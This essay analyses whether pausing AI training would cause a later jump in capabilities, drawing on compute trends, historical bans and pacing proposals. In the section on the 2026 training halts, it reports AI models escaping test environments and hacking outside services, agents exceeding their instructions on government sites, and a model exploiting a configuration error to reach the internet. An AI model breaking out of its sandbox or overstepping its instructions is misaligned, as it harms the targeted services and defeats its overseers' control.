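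AI customers currently want more computing power than they can get. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI estimates that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If a cap on training freed up chips, serving customers would probably take up most of them.

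It is harder to say whether they would go on wanting more for five years. Part of the recent demand comes from models getting better at programming and at working as agents, and a cap would slow those improvements. Companies also get more out of the chips they have. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li 2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute was doing almost twice as much work. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and they might do this less readily if they expected their models to stay much the same.

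So Elmore is probably right that a pause would slow the growth in chip buying, but her remark about Pixar movies fitted 2023 better than it fits 2026. It seems more reasonable to guess that spending would stay level than that it would collapse, and level spending would leave developers with 10 to 14 times as much compute.

### Better methods

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares current and past prices and finds that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves at most a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for better methods, some of which may instead reflect companies accepting lower profits. But this is the price of running models, and customers benefit from lower prices straight away, with or without a pause, so little of this progress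 would pile up.

Training methods are a better guide to the jump. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 95-fold per five years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a team also led by Hans Gundlach looked for the source of this gain by removing well-known innovations from small models and measuring how much worse the models became. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated from the literature that innovations it had not tested added less than another factor of ten. For small models, methods had therefore improved less than 100-fold in eleven years, or about 8-fold per five years.

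The team then trained models of several sizes, using both the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

This means that if researchers found another method like the transformer while training was capped, they would see only part of its benefit in models below the cap. The rest would appear when they trained larger models after the pause, so the jump would be bigger than tests during the pause had suggested.

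Researchers might well find such a method without large training runs. The largest transformer in the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design was trained for three and a half days on eight chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible for researchers limited to eight H100 chips at a time and to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

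That only partly counts against Stein-Perlman's hope that smaller runs would hold back research on methods. Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount needed about doubled each year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them the longer it lasted. He studied models whose developers had published their methods, and the methods that leading companies keep secret may differ.

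An older measurement of the gain from better methods on the same hardware comes from chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke estimated how well the modern chess program Stockfish would play on old computers. On a 1994 desktop PC, it would have played at the level that IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue reached in 1997. Hippke estimated that better methods were worth about a hundredfold increase in compute, or ten years of hardware progress.

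The test measures "overhang" in the older sense and provides little evidence about how fast developers would catch up after a pause. Slow computers also hampered programs based on neural networks more, and those programs are closer to today's AI. The finished Stockfish program can run on a PC from 1994, but programmers in 1994 would have had great trouble developing it, because Stockfish's developers improve it by having volunteers' computers play enormous numbers of test games.

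### Research done by AI

Most of these figures come from a period when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much that has changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the company's performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had in an earlier period, which Mowshowitz (2026) dates from March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

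METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the current pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

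If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens Belrose's premise that progress without a pause would be gradual. If progress is twice as fast, researchers in the worked example have only one late year to lose instead of two. A five-year pause followed by a full jump then helps safety work as long as a late year is worth less than two early ones.

But AI that speeds up research would also speed up the rebound. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a company with more compute can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Research can't be perfectly split into parallel tasks, so he suggests that 3.5 times the compute might make it about 1.9 times as fast. He uses this to argue that the United States can afford to slow down, because its roughly nine-to-one lead over China in compute would let it speed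 up research when it needed to. A company with idle chips at the end of a pause could speed up its research in the same way.

Parrack's figure is close to the square root that Gan assumes, and it can be applied to the stocks in the table. If developers devote the same share of the chips to research as before, progress at a given level of capability becomes:

- twice as fast if the stock is 4 times as large;
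- 3.7 times as fast if it is 14 times as large;
- 10 times as fast if it is 100 times as large.

With the original two late years, the five-year pause in the worked example helps safety work only if a late year is worth less than 3.5, 1.9 or 1.3 early years respectively. So if companies keep spending on chips at the 2025 level, someone who thinks a late year is worth two early ones should be slightly against the pause, considering only the time for safety work.

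These speeds also depend on how much of the recent acceleration came from AI and how much from compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80 percent figure. He models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress 46 percent faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. He thinks AI's own share of the acceleration is below half, because a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more compute for experiments.

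Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict research compute, which a cap on the size of training runs does not do. Under such a cap, companies could keep adding chips and use them to run more AI researchers on smaller experiments, so methods might improve faster during the pause than before it.

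## Cases: how restrictions end

The size of a jump also depends on whether governments lift a limit on training suddenly or gradually, as Stein-Perlman noted for AI Impacts. The available evidence on how limits end comes from past restrictions on other technologies and a few short halts at AI companies in 2026, since measuring the chips can't answer that question.

### Heninger's search

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhang in the history of other technologies. He wanted cases in which something outside a technology stopped its progress, its inputs kept improving, and progress then sped up until it returned to its old trend. The main input for a fast car is its engine, as chips are for AI. He required an outside cause because a technology that stalls on a hard technical problem is a poor guide to one that a government has stopped.

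Heninger used two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of which track the best performance to date. He searched several hundred graphs for a trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend, then looked for the cause of any pause he found. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

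The closest match was the land speed record. It rose through the 1920s and 1930s, until the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and there was little progress until 1963. Engineers had by then developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again just short of the pre-war trend.

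Heninger notes that record-breaking cars have little strategic or economic importance, and that even the most expensive cost only tens of millions of dollars. If more had been at stake, somebody might have built a jet car sooner and progress would have been smoother. The war also ended 18 years before the jump, and for most of those years drivers were free to race but could not buy the best engines. That makes the case more like a restriction on who can get advanced chips than a pause on training.

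Two other graphs had the shape an overhang would produce, but nobody had forbidden work on either technology. The capacity of optical cables stopped growing for a while because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, and then it caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators improved in bursts, as each design reached its limits and physicists replaced it with a better one.

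Prohibition was a real ban on alcohol in the United States, lasting from 1920 to 1933, while American manufacturing improved and producers abroad kept operating. Heninger could not find what alcohol cost to produce before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which he thought did not suggest a large fall in costs. This is weak evidence either way, because the ban ended during the Great Depression and alcohol consumption is a bad measure of how efficiently distillers work.

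Heninger also used nuclear power to show what people expect outside debates about AI. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of looser rules hope that costs will return to 1960s levels, about ten times lower than today. They don't predict the millionfold drop implied by extending the 1960s trend to the present. But Heninger fitted that trend to only four years of data, and he concedes that it probably would not have lasted. One of his readers thought the example supported the overhang argument, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected the industry to grow slowly after deregulation while it rebuilt its workforce and factories, and then to catch up somewhat.

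### Why a ban might not end in a jump

Heninger argues that governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition that passed it still exists when it is due to end and the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences announced a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The Asilomar conference of 1975 replaced the halt with strict guidelines and ruled out certain experiments. Some of those guidelines have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

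If a pause on AI ended this way, developers could use only part of the accumulated compute, and the jump would be smaller. But evidence that Heninger cites in a footnote weakens the argument. Zach Freitas-Groff studied policies that voters narrowly approved in state referendums and found that only about 40 percent were still in force after a few decades, though those that lasted that long tended to stay.

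A ban also drives away money and people. Investors fund a new technology because of what it might become, and even a temporary ban makes that future look doubtful. Heninger thinks investment could return quickly after a ban, but replacing people who had chosen other careers would take longer. He expects this effect mainly when people believe a ban will last more than a few years, so it does little to address concerns about overhang from shorter pauses. The effect is also weaker for AI now than it was in 2023, because AI systems do a growing share of the research and a company can restart them as soon as a ban ends.

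Like Elmore, Heninger expected a pause to slow progress in chips by reducing demand for them. AI is a major market for GPUs, whereas racing drivers were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, which kept improving without them. But under a cap on training, customers of existing models could pay for better chips, much as airlines and air forces paid for better engines.

### The naval treaties

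One reader offered the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the great powers agreed to limits that largely stopped them from building new battleship fleets. The treaty ended in 1936. During the Second World War, by this reader's count, the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, 27 of them full-size. Aircraft had improved greatly while the treaty limited ships, so the new carriers were also far more useful than earlier ones. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-size one and calculated that American carrier strength had grown about eightfold by 1945.

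Heninger had not considered the treaties and looked for data. He found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. Bean, who writes the blog Naval Gazing, then convinced him that the figures were unreliable. They did not separate warships from support ships, or active ships from reserves, and at some points they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger added that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. Bean agreed that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. He said that with neither the treaties nor the war, it would not have had more than thirty full-size carriers in 1945.

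Heninger and Bean seem to be right about this. If the treaties had caused an overhang, ships would have suddenly become more capable. The number of ships is poor evidence of an overhang because it mostly reflects wartime spending.

The treaties are more useful as an example of how rivals evade and then abandon an agreement. The reader noted that the United States got more performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left. The reader expected an AI pause to end similarly, with governments abandoning it because of a war or a rival's breakthrough and then spending as much as they could. That would be far more abrupt than the gradual loosening of the recombinant DNA rules, and the extra spending would add to any jump from accumulated chips.

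### What so few cases can show

Heninger concluded that AI progress was more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to catch up, although he still thought overhang was plausible and worth considering. The hundreds of graphs support this conclusion less strongly than their number suggests, because a technology's graph is evidence about what happens after an outside stop only if something outside the technology once stopped its progress. Heninger writes that many of the graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he does not say how many of those pauses had an outside cause, or whether the inputs kept improving during them.

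There are probably very few comparable cases. If there were five and none ended in a jump, the true chance of a jump could still be nearly one half. With a 45 percent chance each time, five cases in a row would end without a jump about one time in twenty.

He also began by looking for graphs that returned to their old trend, so he was more likely to miss a technology that progressed twice as fast after a pause but never fully caught up. In AI, even a partial catch-up could leave safety researchers with fewer years late in the technology's development.

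AI may also have a different bottleneck from these technologies. A reader of the AI Impacts blog expected many technologies not to develop an overhang because their bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a ban stops. For AI the bottleneck may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is a strong objection to relying on Heninger's cases, since companies have achieved much of AI's recent progress by spending more on compute. The objection is weaker for progress that came from better methods, because researchers need to run experiments to find them.

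Another reader suggested looking at inputs whose prices fell quickly after their patents expired, and checking how much more of the final product companies then made. That would at least provide more cases of an input suddenly becoming cheap, though nobody had paused work on the product.

### The training halts of 2026

AI companies have since stopped some of their own training. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, were still on hold, while smaller runs continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

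OpenAI had separately slowed work on a new model called Astra because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay was short, and by 1 September the company was setting out the safeguards for releasing the model in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

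OpenAI announced a second halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A later Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), instead attributes the halt to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

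These halts are much too short to test the overhang objection. At the rates Epoch AI measured, the computation a dollar buys increases by about 1.5 percent in two weeks, and training runs grow by about 6 percent. Even if the largest runs stopped growing for two months, chips would improve by only about 7 percent in that time. Nobody could distinguish so small an effect from the ordinary differences between models. The halts were also partial, and none of these reports measures how fast OpenAI's models improved afterwards.

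These cases are better evidence of how a company ends a halt when it makes the decision alone. OpenAI set a condition instead of a date, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it decided for itself when it had met that condition. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems emerged. A company that stops alone also risks losing ground to competitors, which is a reason to keep halts short. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Short halts like OpenAI's let very little compute pile up, but they give safety researchers little extra time.

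### Plans to slow down without stopping

Several plans from late 2026 would slow AI development for longer without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. He thinks pacing is different because it means choosing a speed, and going faster when security and resilience allow. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Some compute could still build up under pacing, and each decision to go faster would release part of it. The releases could be small if they came often, but that depends on how governments or companies slow development.

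Amodei, who favours pacing and rejects a pause, wants developers to spend the time they gain on safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the compute for that research should come from. If a company takes it from capabilities research, AI advances more slowly, and the company could later move the compute back. If it takes the compute from customers instead, AI reaches each level of capability when it otherwise would have, so there is no lost progress to catch up on and no resulting jump in capabilities.

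In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves. The approach gives governments and the public no extra time to adapt, which was one reason for wanting a slower takeoff.

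Larsen and Dean would take compute from capabilities research and give much of it to customers. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Because the cap is a percentage, the permitted compute grows whenever a company buys more chips. A company that has 100 units of compute and uses 64 for capabilities research, as in their illustration, would have to cut the 64 to 15. If its total compute then quadrupled in a year, the cap would allow 60 units, almost as much as before.

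Such a cap could stay in place indefinitely while research compute kept growing at its usual rate. It is close to the kind of limit that Belrose doubted governments would have the patience to maintain. If it ended suddenly after that first year, the company could go from 60 units of compute to 256. Progress would then be roughly twice as fast, by Parrack's estimate of how research speeds up with compute.

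The plan would at least make this reserve visible. Companies would regularly publish how they divided their compute, including how much was idle, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. A government could then see how much compute a company might move back into capabilities research, and raise the cap in steps.

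Some supporters of pacing don't want that reserve to be small. Parrack's argument that the United States has room to slow down relies on the kind of rapid catch-up that Belrose fears.

Another way to slow down is to limit which models may do AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a proposal that companies use only models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively judge a compute cap to be as good as this deployment lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits.

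Ending the two rules would also have different effects. With a nine-month lag, the newest models would never be more than nine months ahead of those permitted for AI research, however long the rule lasted. If the rule ended suddenly, the immediate gain would be nine months of progress in the models used for research. The same post also considers a freeze, which would permanently bar companies from using models above a fixed level for AI research. The gap would then keep growing as long as companies kept training better models.

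Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. One of their suggestions is an international agreement that MIRI has proposed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips, checked how their owners used them and banned research leading towards superintelligence. The agreement would last until AI development could continue safely.

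The research ban would slow the build-up of better methods. Tracking chips would make secret use harder but would not by itself stop the number of chips from growing, and people could keep using existing AI applications. A member that left the agreement, as Japan left the naval treaties, could start using the chips that ran those applications for training.
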